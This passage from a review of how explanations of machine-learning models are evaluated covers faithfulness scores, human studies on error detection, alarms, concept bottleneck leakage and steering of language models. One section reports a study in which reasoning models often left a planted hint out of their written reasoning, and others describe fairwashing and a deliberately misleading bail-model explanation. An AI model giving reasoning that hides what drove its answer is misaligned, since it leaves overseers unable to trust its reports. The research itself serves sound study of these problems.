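Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE, which measures how accurately the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output on their own. It uses real cases from the dataset rather than altered inputs, and it doesn't need a correct explanation to compare against. They used AXE to detect "fairwashing", in which a company designs a model so that an explanation hides the model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race.

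But AXE can give a good score to an explanation that confuses association with cause, a mistake SHAP explanations can also make with windscreen wipers and driving errors. If a risk score depends only on the number of past arrests, and older defendants in the data tend to have more arrests, an explanation that names age as the reason could still get a good AXE score.

Singh and colleagues propose Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), which keeps the altered images but penalises large heat maps. Its base score rises when the network predicts accurately from the highlighted region and poorly from the rest. MSI then subtracts the share of the image that the map highlights. The two heat maps described earlier had almost equal base scores, 0.864 and 0.868. The smaller map highlighted 0.247 of the image and the larger one 0.887, so their final scores were 0.617 and −0.019.

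This matches most people's idea of a good explanation, but it mixes faithfulness with plausibility. If a network relies on the overall brightness of an X-ray, as some COVID-19 detectors may have relied on contrast, a faithful map must cover most of the image and will therefore score lower. Singh and colleagues also trained a small network to produce heat maps that do well on an approximation of MSI. A high MSI for those maps is weak evidence that they are faithful, for the reason Lipton gave about methods tuned to please their readers. But the researchers also report good results on other measures.

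### Written reasoning in language models

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the explanation is in words, so there is no heat map to compare with the output. Researchers can still test whether the explanation is faithful by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model reports it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer.

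When a question includes a hint and the model changes its answer to the hinted one, the hint probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. If a hint changes 40 answers and the model acknowledges it in 10 of them, the score is 25%. After an adjustment for answers that would have changed by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25% and DeepSeek R1 averaged 39%. In most cases, then, a reader would have seen an argument that looked complete but didn't mention the hint. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the scores at first, but they soon levelled off.

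The test is better at showing that a model's reasoning is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful. A model that mentions every planted hint might still leave out other influences, and researchers cannot plant hints for influences they have not thought of. Both models also date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Researchers can also introduce a known cause by disturbing the input. In the driving study by Priyadershi and colleagues, the written reasoning often stayed the same when a disturbance to the camera images changed the planned path. The reasoning left out what had changed the path, though it was not necessarily false, since "slow down for the stop sign" can be a sound reason for two different paths.

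## Do explanations help people notice a model's errors?

A heat map can get a good deletion score or match a radiologist's outline without helping anyone catch an error. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to show them to people and record what those people decide. Many of these experiments use volunteers recruited online and everyday tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, because hundreds of people can take part and the researchers know the right answers.

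### Predicting a model's output

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from the input and the explanation. Someone who understands a model should know roughly what it will do, so researchers often use simulatability as a test of understanding. They can measure it as the share of outputs a person predicts correctly, or as the average gap between prediction and output if the model outputs a number.

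Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, also take speed into account, because they regard fast, accurate answers as a sign of intuitive understanding. Their information transfer rate is the mutual information between a person's answers and the model's, divided by the average number of seconds per answer. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one set of answers reveals about the other. For a person's answer *h* and a model's answer *m*:

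Mutual information = sum over all pairs of *p*(*h*, *m*) × log₂[*p*(*h*, *m*) / (*p*(*h*) × *p*(*m*))]

Suppose a person and a model each label half of a set of film reviews positive and half negative, and they agree on 80% of them. The probability is then 0.4 that both say positive, 0.4 that both say negative, and 0.1 for each of the two ways they can disagree. If their labels were unrelated, all four probabilities would be 0.25. The mutual information between their labels is therefore 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.278 bits. At 5 seconds a review, the rate is 0.056 bits a second. With 90% agreement, these figures rise to 0.531 bits and 0.106 bits a second.

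Schmidt and Biessmann asked online workers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some saw the plain text, while others saw it with three words highlighted. These words were chosen either by LIME or by a simpler method based on how closely each word's presence was associated with the model's predictions.

| | No highlights | LIME | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
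| Seconds per review | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Rate, compared with the model (bits a second) | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Rate, compared with the true labels (bits a second) | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Trust ratio | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.22 |

The highlights made workers faster and more accurate, but it is less clear that they helped anyone understand the model. The workers never saw the model's predictions or knew that it existed, and they were trying to give the right answer, not the model's. Because the model was right about 87% of the time, anything that made the workers more accurate would also tend to make them agree with it more often.

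The trust ratio in the last row is the rate measured against the model's predictions divided by the rate measured against the true labels. A ratio above 1 means that people's answers carry more information about the model's predictions than about the true labels, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as too much trust in the model. By that standard, the method that made workers most accurate also made them trust the model too much.

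Miller (2022) argues in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that the ratio measures agreement rather than reliance. Two readers who miss the same sarcastic joke will make the same mistake without either trusting the other. Miller suggests showing people the case without the explanation or the model's answer, then asking whether they want to answer it themselves or leave it to the model. Researchers should also vary how good the model is, because an explanation doesn't help people if it raises their trust in good and bad models alike.

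The ratio is also least sensitive to blind copying when the model's errors are rare. Suppose someone copies every answer of a model that is right 90% of the time on a balanced two-way task. Their answers have 1 bit of mutual information with the model's answers and 0.531 bits with the truth, so the ratio is 1.88. If the model is right 99% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.09, although the person still accepts every error the model makes.

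### A clear formula and a large mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output notice when that output is unreasonable. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but kept the predictions the same for almost every apartment.

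One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, making it far too high, and nothing on the screen flagged the error.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't, so their estimates were worse. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

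In the third experiment, people instead estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, then could revise their estimates. This time, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistake. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people in the earlier experiments, and that pricing the apartment first made them look at its layout.

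To test this, in the fourth experiment they showed some people a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked them to take it into account. The message didn't say the prediction was wrong. People who saw it corrected the price more, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. Among people who didn't see the message, those with the formula again did worse.

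This is good evidence that people can be able to simulate a model without being able to detect its errors, because the main finding appeared in three of the four experiments and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. But they tested one simple model on lay people, and measured error detection on only a few apartments. The researchers themselves also found the flaw by reading the formula. They saw that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and invented an apartment to exploit this. The formula therefore helped people who had time to search it for weaknesses, but not people who were trying to price an apartment.

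### Explaining an error that people know about

Explanations might be more useful to someone who already knows an output is wrong and wants to know why. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* tested this with 150 online workers. Each worker saw a photograph and its correct label, learned that a computer had misidentified the photograph, and tried to pick the computer's wrong label from five options. Some also saw five heat maps, made with three methods.

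The heat maps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 81% of the time without them and 73% with them. The second experiment used the same photographs in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. Accuracy was 73% without heat maps and 63% with them.

The harm was greatest where a classifier had confused similar-looking objects or relied on the background, as when it labelled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain". For the background errors in the second experiment, the maps reduced people's accuracy from 59% to 41%. An accurate heat map should help most with this kind of error, because it would highlight the background instead of an object. However, there were only 18 such photographs, and seeing five maps at once may have confused people more than one good map would have.

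### Accepting or rejecting an output

A doctor or lawyer who uses a model usually has to decide whether to accept a particular output. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues asked 139 people, many from a Berlin university, to judge whether an image classifier had been right (*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2024). Participants saw the photograph, the correct label and one kind of explanation, but not the classifier's answer. The classifier was right in half the cases. The table shows how often participants thought it was right.

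| Explanation | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Accuracy of people's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75% | 36% | 70% |
| Grad-CAM | 78% | 58% | 60% |
| LRP | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| SHAP | 34% | 22% | 56% |
| LIME | 59% | 50% | 55% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 53% |

Confidence scores, which showed how sure the classifier was of its top three labels, helped people most. Grad-CAM led people to accept more than half of the classifier's wrong outputs, so they caught fewer errors than they would have by guessing at random. SHAP seems to have done best on the errors, but mainly because it made people doubt the classifier's outputs in general, including two thirds of the correct ones.

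People's overall accuracy can hide this problem when a model is usually right. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and people accept its outputs at the rates in the table. They would make the right decision in about 748 cases with Grad-CAM and about 741 with confidence scores, so Grad-CAM looks slightly better. But they would accept 58 of the 100 wrong outputs with Grad-CAM, compared with 36 with confidence scores.

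People in that experiment knew the correct label but not the classifier's, which is the reverse of what a user knows in a silent failure. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested the user's situation with 320 lay people. Each person saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training photographs with that label that the classifier treated as most similar to the one shown.

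The explanations helped with photographs of everyday objects. After the researchers weighted the results to match the mix of easy and hard photographs in the full collection, an automatic confidence threshold made the right decision for 80.8% of photographs. People who saw the confidence score were right for 84.8%, and people who also saw a heat map were right for up to 88.8%. But one of the heat maps came from a program that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph without using the classifier. People who saw this heat map also beat the threshold by at least six percentage points, so at least some of the benefit did not come from learning the classifier's reasons.

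On photographs of 120 dog breeds, people who saw confidence scores or heat maps did worse than the automatic threshold, which was right 81.1% of the time. Only the group that saw similar photographs did better, at 82.9%. The researchers also altered some photographs almost invisibly so that the classifier mislabelled them. People were more likely to accept these wrong labels when shown heat maps or similar photographs than when shown the confidence score alone.

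Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether professionals do better in their own field. Their study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, as The Hospitalist reports. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), they saw two of the cases without an AI prediction, to establish how accurate they were on their own. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would see explanations with the predictions.

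Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises an experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had systematically biased, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The clinicians judged written cases in a survey, so they could not order tests or examine patients. Still, this experiment is the most relevant of these to medicine, and it suggests that professional training does not enable people to spot a model's errors from its explanations.

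### Shortcuts that nobody has named

An explanation could also reveal a fault in the model as a whole, such as reliance on the markers at the edge of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on shortcuts and tested whether people noticed. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them that the classifier might rely on a shortcut.

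Among people who didn't receive that hint, those who saw no explanation gave a classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4. Those who saw heat maps, TCAV's concept scores or a list of the most influential training images gave it a median of 3, the middle of the scale. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had received the hint, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. Those who saw heat maps or training images still gave it a median of 3.

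A shortcut can be hard to see in a heat map because the map shows only what is in the image. If a model relies on a hospital's tag, a heat map of an X-ray without the tag cannot highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise people who suspect a shortcut to choose images that contain it and examine the class they think it predicts. Even then, heat maps of hand X-rays often highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it, and heat maps were unreliable for models that relied on a blurred background.

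*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. But a person may not notice a shortcut even if the explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

### Do automatic scores predict whether people benefit?

Researchers could avoid most of these experiments if scores that need no human participants predicted how much an explanation helps people. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely three such scores were related to the accuracy of people who used a heat map. Each score compares the map with a box someone has drawn around the object. One is the hit rate, and the other two are based on IoU, the overlap between the map and the box.

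The highest correlation was 0.22, for IoU with Grad-CAM on everyday objects, so the score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. The correlations for Grad-CAM on dogs, and for the other heat-map method on both sets of photographs, were between −0.12 and 0.07. So a developer who chooses the heat map with the best overlap has little reason to expect users to make better decisions with it.

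These results do not rule out a useful automatic score. All three scores measure plausibility, so the experiment did not test faithfulness scores such as deletion or infidelity. The correlations also cover only photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, and a score might be better or worse at predicting whether people catch errors.

### How a plausible reason hides an error

Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a network's output but not how, which may encourage people to accept wrong outputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. If a classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, another colourful bird, a map that highlights the bird will look equally sensible with either label. A user who sees that the classifier used the right part of the image then becomes more confident in the wrong label.

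People also tend to generalise from one sensible explanation to the whole model. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, describe a network that correctly classified a positive film review. SHAP gave the word "memorable" a high score of 0.48, and a reader might conclude that the network gives at least as much weight to even more positive words, such as "flawless". When the researchers checked this rule across many reviews, it held for only 3.1% of those words. To make it true about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range of scores to between −0.01 and 1, which is almost uninformative about the network. The explanation may have been accurate for the original review, but it was misleading about how the network treats other reviews.

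A deliberately misleading explanation can have a much larger effect. Labarta and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who built a model that made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race and gender. Their explanation of the model instead named acceptable features, such as previous time in jail. The 41 participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model with this explanation as without it, although its decisions were the same.

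An honest explanation can also make people accept more of a model's outputs, right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 study of text tasks by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in which explanations improved the joint performance of people and models because people accepted more of the models' answers, whether or not they were correct. Accepting more answers works well on average if the model is usually right. But a lawyer who would have looked up a doubtful citation and found the error may not bother after reading a convincing explanation of why the case is relevant.

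### When explanations helped

The explanations that helped most gave people evidence they could judge for themselves. A worker who sees the word "hilarious" highlighted in a film review can read the sentence and decide whether the writer meant it. Someone who sees three photographs of lorikeets can notice that the bird in front of her has different markings. Similar photographs did not help with the altered dog photographs because the wrong breed often looked so much like the right one that most people could not tell them apart.

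Knowing how models work seems to matter less than knowing the subject. Labarta and colleagues found that experience with machine learning had no significant effect. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their everyday-objects test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were right 77% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68% of the time. These results were roughly the same as those of lay people, although the groups were very small.

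Explanations can also expose a shortcut if it is obvious enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used LIME to show that a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on snow to identify wolves (noted by Adebayo and colleagues). Significantly fewer people trusted the classifier after they saw an explanation that highlighted this fault (also described by Labarta and colleagues). Snow is easy to recognize as irrelevant, but few people would know whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a sign of disease or of a particular scanner.

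Even with highlights, workers took about seven seconds to judge a short film review, and a driver often has less. Doctors and lawyers have more time, and could form their own view before seeing the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend this because people who priced the apartments before seeing the model were not misled by its formula.

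## Can a measured explanation give a warning and a way to correct the error?

People often accept a wrong output when its explanation looks sensible. A program can check the explanation regardless of how sensible it looks, by computing a number from it and raising an alarm when that number is unusual. Researchers have also tried to correct errors by changing the part of a model that an explanation identifies, but warning and correction need separate evidence.

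### Turning an explanation into an alarm

Suppose a network steers a car from camera images, and on ordinary roads its heat maps place 50% to 70% of their weight on the lane markings. A program can calculate this share for every new image. If fog hides the markings and the share falls to 15%, the program sounds an alarm, and it doesn't need the correct steering angle to do so. ThirdEye (Stocco et al., 2022) uses attention maps to predict misbehaviour in simulated driving.

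Such an alarm can catch only the errors that change the explanation. It would probably miss the bee-eater labelled as a lorikeet, because the heat map still highlights the bird. It would probably also miss the errors of a COVID-19 detector that relies on the markers in every X-ray.

How useful an alarm is depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and an alarm goes off in 80% of those cases and in 10% of the cases the model gets right.

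| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong output** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Right output** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, point to a real error, but checking 135 cases at random would find only about seven errors. The error rate is 1.2% among the cases without an alarm, compared with 5% overall, which leaves 10 silent failures. If the model made only 5 errors in 1,000 cases, the same alarm would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. A doctor who had to check 25 correct outputs for every error might soon ignore the alarm.

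An alarm based on explanations is worth having only if it catches errors that a simpler confidence score misses. Suppose a confidence threshold has already produced the results in the table. If the explanation alarm catches the same 40 errors, it adds only false alarms. If it has the same error rates but its mistakes are independent of the threshold's, it catches 8 of the remaining 10 errors and adds about 86 false alarms. People would then have to check about 229 cases to find 48 errors.

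### Captions that reveal a failing classifier

*Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* compared an alarm of this kind with a confidence threshold. Its system describes a photograph with a caption and ten question-answer pairs, then uses only that text to predict which of 80 kinds of object are present. The system will probably miss a giraffe if the text never mentions one.

The researchers showed people 1,000 photographs with the generated text and asked them to mark any object that the text had missed or invented. The system had made 1,202 errors. People reported 864 errors, and 521 of these reports (60%) were right, so they found 43% of the system's errors. Their reports were right more often for missed objects (81%) than for invented ones (44%). An automatic detector found 36% of the errors, and 42% of its reports were right.

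The researchers then discarded the suspicious predictions and measured the mean average precision of the rest. This score is high when photographs that contain an object rank above those that do not.

| Who or what rejected predictions | Share kept | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 54.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 93% | 66.1% |
| Automatic detector | 93% | 79.8% |
| People | 96% | 84.2% |

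The detector did much better than the confidence threshold while rejecting the same share of predictions. However, the text may not be the reason for these results, because both the people and the detector also had the image. Someone who sees a horse in a photograph knows without the caption that "horse" should be among the labels. The detector had also trained on examples of the system's errors, while the threshold used the system's raw score. A fairer test would have included a detector trained on the same errors but without the text.

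The text also made the system less accurate. Its mean average precision was 56.0%, compared with 61.1% for a classifier that used the image directly. It rose to 72.2% when people wrote the captions and answers, so the generated descriptions were the weakness.

### Alarms for language models

In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that 8.8% of a mathematics model's answers were silent failures. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on 500 word problems, and used the stability of its internal activations as a measure of confidence. Their program runs each problem twice and calculates how similar each layer's activations are across the two runs. It then multiplies the average similarity by a penalty for variation between layers. An answer counts as confident if the result is at least 0.65 out of 1.

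| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 56 | 249 |
| **Wrong answer** | 44 | 151 |

The 8.8% silent failure rate is low mainly because few answers counted as stable. An alarm based on this measure would flag 400 of the 500 answers. Of the 100 it let through, 44% would be wrong, compared with 38% of those it flagged. Someone who accepted only the stable answers would therefore do slightly worse than someone who accepted everything, although the difference could be due to chance. A silent failure rate means little without the number of alarms, because an alarm that always went off would reduce the rate to zero.

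Sahoo and colleagues also combine stability with two other measures into a single score for how faithful the model's internal reasoning is. They report that this score correlates at −0.21 with correctness, but averages 0.79 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones. These results conflict, because a score that is higher on average for right answers must correlate positively with correctness. They attribute the negative figure to the cut-off they used to classify answers as faithful. They did not compare stability or the combined score with the probabilities the model gave to its own answers, so it is unclear whether looking inside the network added any information.

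Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a score that uses only the text the model writes. "Reference-free" means that the score does not require the right answer. It combines four measures:

- how likely each step of the reasoning is to be valid
- whether the reasoning supports the answer
- how often the model gives the same answer when asked again
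- how similar the reasoning is each time it reaches that answer

A program tests whether the reasoning supports the answer by changing one important step and checking whether the answer changes in the expected direction. If altering a subtraction does not change the final figure, the written reasoning probably did not determine that figure.

The system combines the four measures in a weighted geometric mean, so high values cannot fully make up for a very low one. With equal weights, three measures of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give (0.9³ × 0.1)^¼, or 0.52, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary average. The system accepts answers with high scores, sends those with low scores for review and abstains on the rest.

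Shukla and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. In their example, a shopkeeper buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The model calculates the profit as $10, then adds an unexplained adjustment of $5 to get the correct $15. A user who needs only the profit is not harmed, but the same reasoning could fail on the next problem. The score might also catch wrong answers, since many of them result from invalid steps. It would be less likely to catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, especially if the model that checks the steps makes the same mistake.

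The paper sets out a plan for testing the score and reports no results. The method would use an estimated 12 to 25 times as much text as a single answer. It also abstains unless at least two altered steps pass a series of checks. If each attempt had a 55% chance of passing, the method would abstain 42.5% of the time with three attempts and 13.1% of the time with five.

### Concept bottleneck models

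An alarm flags a case for the user to recheck, whereas a concept bottleneck model, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, is designed to let her correct the error. One part of the model estimates how strongly each named concept is present in the input, and another predicts the label from those estimates. If the user sees that an estimate is wrong, she can replace it, and the model recalculates the label.

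Suppose a model grades arthritis in the knee from two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1:

Severity = 0.5 + 2 × bone spur + 1 × narrowed joint

For one X-ray, the model scores the bone spur at 0.1 and the narrowing at 0.8, which gives a severity of 1.5. A doctor who can see a clear bone spur changes the spur's score to 1, and the severity rises to 3.3. She corrects the grade without retraining the model or knowing its weights. A heat map might have highlighted the knee, but she could not have corrected the grade by editing it.

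In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite Koh and colleagues' work on knee X-rays as a case in which such corrections significantly improved performance. They also caution that experts have to choose and label the concepts, and that a list made for one task often does not suit another. The model gives no warning when a concept is wrong, so the doctor still has to check the concepts against the X-ray, although checking for a bone spur is a more specific task than checking a diagnosis.

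### Leakage

Correcting a concept works as intended only if the label depends on the named concepts alone and each score measures what its name suggests. Researchers call information that reaches the label in some other way "leakage". A concept score can itself carry such information. For example, if a model tended to score bone spurs slightly higher in images from one hospital, its second part could use the difference to work out where the X-ray came from.

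Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage on the standard test for these models, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They first trained classifiers to predict the species only from the concepts a person had marked in each photograph, such as "curved beak". The best was right 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept models are right more than 70% of the time, so the marked concepts do not seem to account for all their accuracy. The comparison is rough, because a single online worker labelled each photograph and an image can contain finer evidence than a yes-or-no label.

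The researchers then tested whether models bypass their concept scores by comparing each model's accuracy with that of a simple classifier that received only those scores. The original design, trained on labels for individual photographs, was right 58% of the time and the classifier 57%, so little information seems to have bypassed the scores. A popular variant, the concept embedding model, stores extra numbers for each concept. It was right 68% of the time, but the classifier using only its scores was right 52% of the time. A user who edited this variant's visible scores would be changing only part of the information behind the prediction.

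Much of the leakage was in the concept scores themselves. A simple classifier could identify the species from the scores 72% of the time when each score could depend on most of the image, but only 43% of the time when each score had to come from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The accuracy of the concepts fell much less, from 96% to 90%. Much of the extra information therefore came from outside the patch that showed the concept.

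In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so a user would have seen the prediction change while the concepts meant to explain it stayed almost the same.

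Saralajew and colleagues explain why this makes corrections unreliable. If the score for "curved beak" measures how much the whole bird looks like a certain species, the second part of the model learns to treat it as evidence for that species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score then enters a number that means something different from what the model learned.

They did not test any corrections, however, so the audit does not show how often corrections would fail. They also do not argue for removing all leakage, since a list of concepts may be incomplete and extra information can make the model more accurate. Their most restricted model had little leakage, but its scores identified the species only 25% to 43% of the time, depending on the labels. A hospital might have to choose between a more accurate model and one that its doctors can correct more reliably.

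### Correcting missed emergencies from inside a language model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether methods for interpreting language models could correct dangerous medical errors. They used 400 short patient cases. Physicians had classified 144 as hazards that required action and 256 as benign. The hazards included anaphylaxis and drug interactions, but also privacy concerns and patients who did not take their medicine. Each model read a case and wrote a recommendation, which a program searched for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider".

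One of the two models, Steerling-8B, is a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 named concepts. It detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). The other, Qwen 2.5 7B, is an ordinary language model. It detected 65 (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the benign cases.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The best probe of Qwen had a ROC-AUC of 98.2%, so it almost always ranked a hazard above a benign case. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen contains nearly all the information needed for the task but often fails to use it. They then tried four ways to make the models use it.

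With Steerling, they chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with detecting each type of hazard and set them to fixed values. With Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and raised the 20 features most closely associated with hazards to their average level in the cases Qwen had detected.

The remaining two methods, activation patching and the truthfulness separator vector, are nearly the same. For each, the researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the hazards it detected and over those it missed, and used the difference as a direction. They then moved Qwen's activations in that direction while it wrote its answer. They applied patching in layer 22 and the separator vector in layer 23. The table shows the best result they highlight for each method, along with a random control for Steerling. Steerling's results cover only the cases written by physicians.

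| Method | Model | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features raised | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

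Changing Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. The researchers note that 99.9% of Steerling's concept scores were below 0.01, so the concepts may have contributed very little to its answers. If so, most of the relevant information bypassed the concepts, which is an extreme form of leakage.

The separator vector did best. It would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, or 56% of the total, but it left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. At strength 1 it corrected five misses and lost five detections, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At strength 5 it clearly beat a random direction, which corrected three misses and lost nine detections. The researchers ran out of computing time before finishing the same comparison at strength 10.

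### How much did the model know?

The claim that Qwen internally represented the hazards it missed depends on the probe having detected the hazards themselves. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. A probe could therefore do well by detecting which cases physicians had written, just as the pneumonia network could do well by identifying the hospital. A rule that used only the source of each case would have a ROC-AUC of about 83%.

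However, the probe must have detected something about the cases beyond their source. About 30% of the possible pairs of one hazard and one benign case come from the same source. Even if the probe ranked every other pair correctly, it would need to rank roughly 94% of these same-source pairs correctly to reach 98.2%.

The probe may have detected something fairly superficial. A probe of the first layer, where the network has done little processing, already had a ROC-AUC of 96.4%, so much of the information may lie in the words of the message, such as the names of drugs or symptoms. A classifier trained directly on those words might do nearly as well. If so, the probe would show that the text contained the evidence, but not that Qwen had understood it. The probe had also learned from the physicians' labels what counted as a hazard, which Qwen had to infer from a short prompt. Testing the probe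 on the physician-written cases alone, and comparing it with a classifier that uses only the words, would help show whether it detects more than the wording.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the information encoded in Qwen and its output, but they calculate it by subtracting the share of hazards Qwen detected from the probe's ROC-AUC, which is a different kind of measure. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe was right in 96% of all cases and Qwen in 70%, a gap of 26 points.

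Some of the remaining gap comes from the search for key phrases. Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program did not recognise as a call for action. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. About half of the errors the researchers tried to correct may therefore not have been errors, and some of the 19 corrections may have changed only the wording. The researchers argue that the faulty list affected the original and altered answers equally.

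The results also don't include the effect on benign cases. A change that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everyone would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections, but it would be useless for triage. Without the number of new false alarms, nobody can tell whether the separator vector improved Qwen's judgment or only made it more cautious. The researchers also tested the vector on the same cases they used to calculate it, so it might do worse on new patients.

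The autoencoder had little chance of succeeding. The researchers trained it on the 400 cases alone because no ready-made one existed for Qwen. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features (9%) were active at once, far above the usual share of under 1%. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the change may have been too weak to affect the answers. Both models are small by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of what these methods could do with larger ones.

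### The case for actionable interpretability

Two position papers from 2026, which share two authors, are more hopeful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* defines research as actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose other than understanding the model. It argues that researchers should judge their work by whether it leads to such decisions. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

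The paper's best examples mostly concern developers. In one, researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot, removed the harmful ones and achieved record results with a third of the data. Others have used similar methods to find mislabelled training examples. One example for end-users is a system that combines GPT-4 with written rules to extract data from clinical records, so that radiologists can check how it reached each result. The paper also cites a system that matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost by passing on uncertain cases, but that is closer to a success for confidence scores than for explanations.

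Lee and colleagues describe a more direct correction, called Sieve. It uses sparse autoencoders trained on public collections of code to find features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Raising those features made a language model better at tasks that required regular expressions. Unlike the autoencoder in the triage experiment, these were trained on a large amount of relevant material, and the target was much narrower than "medical hazard".

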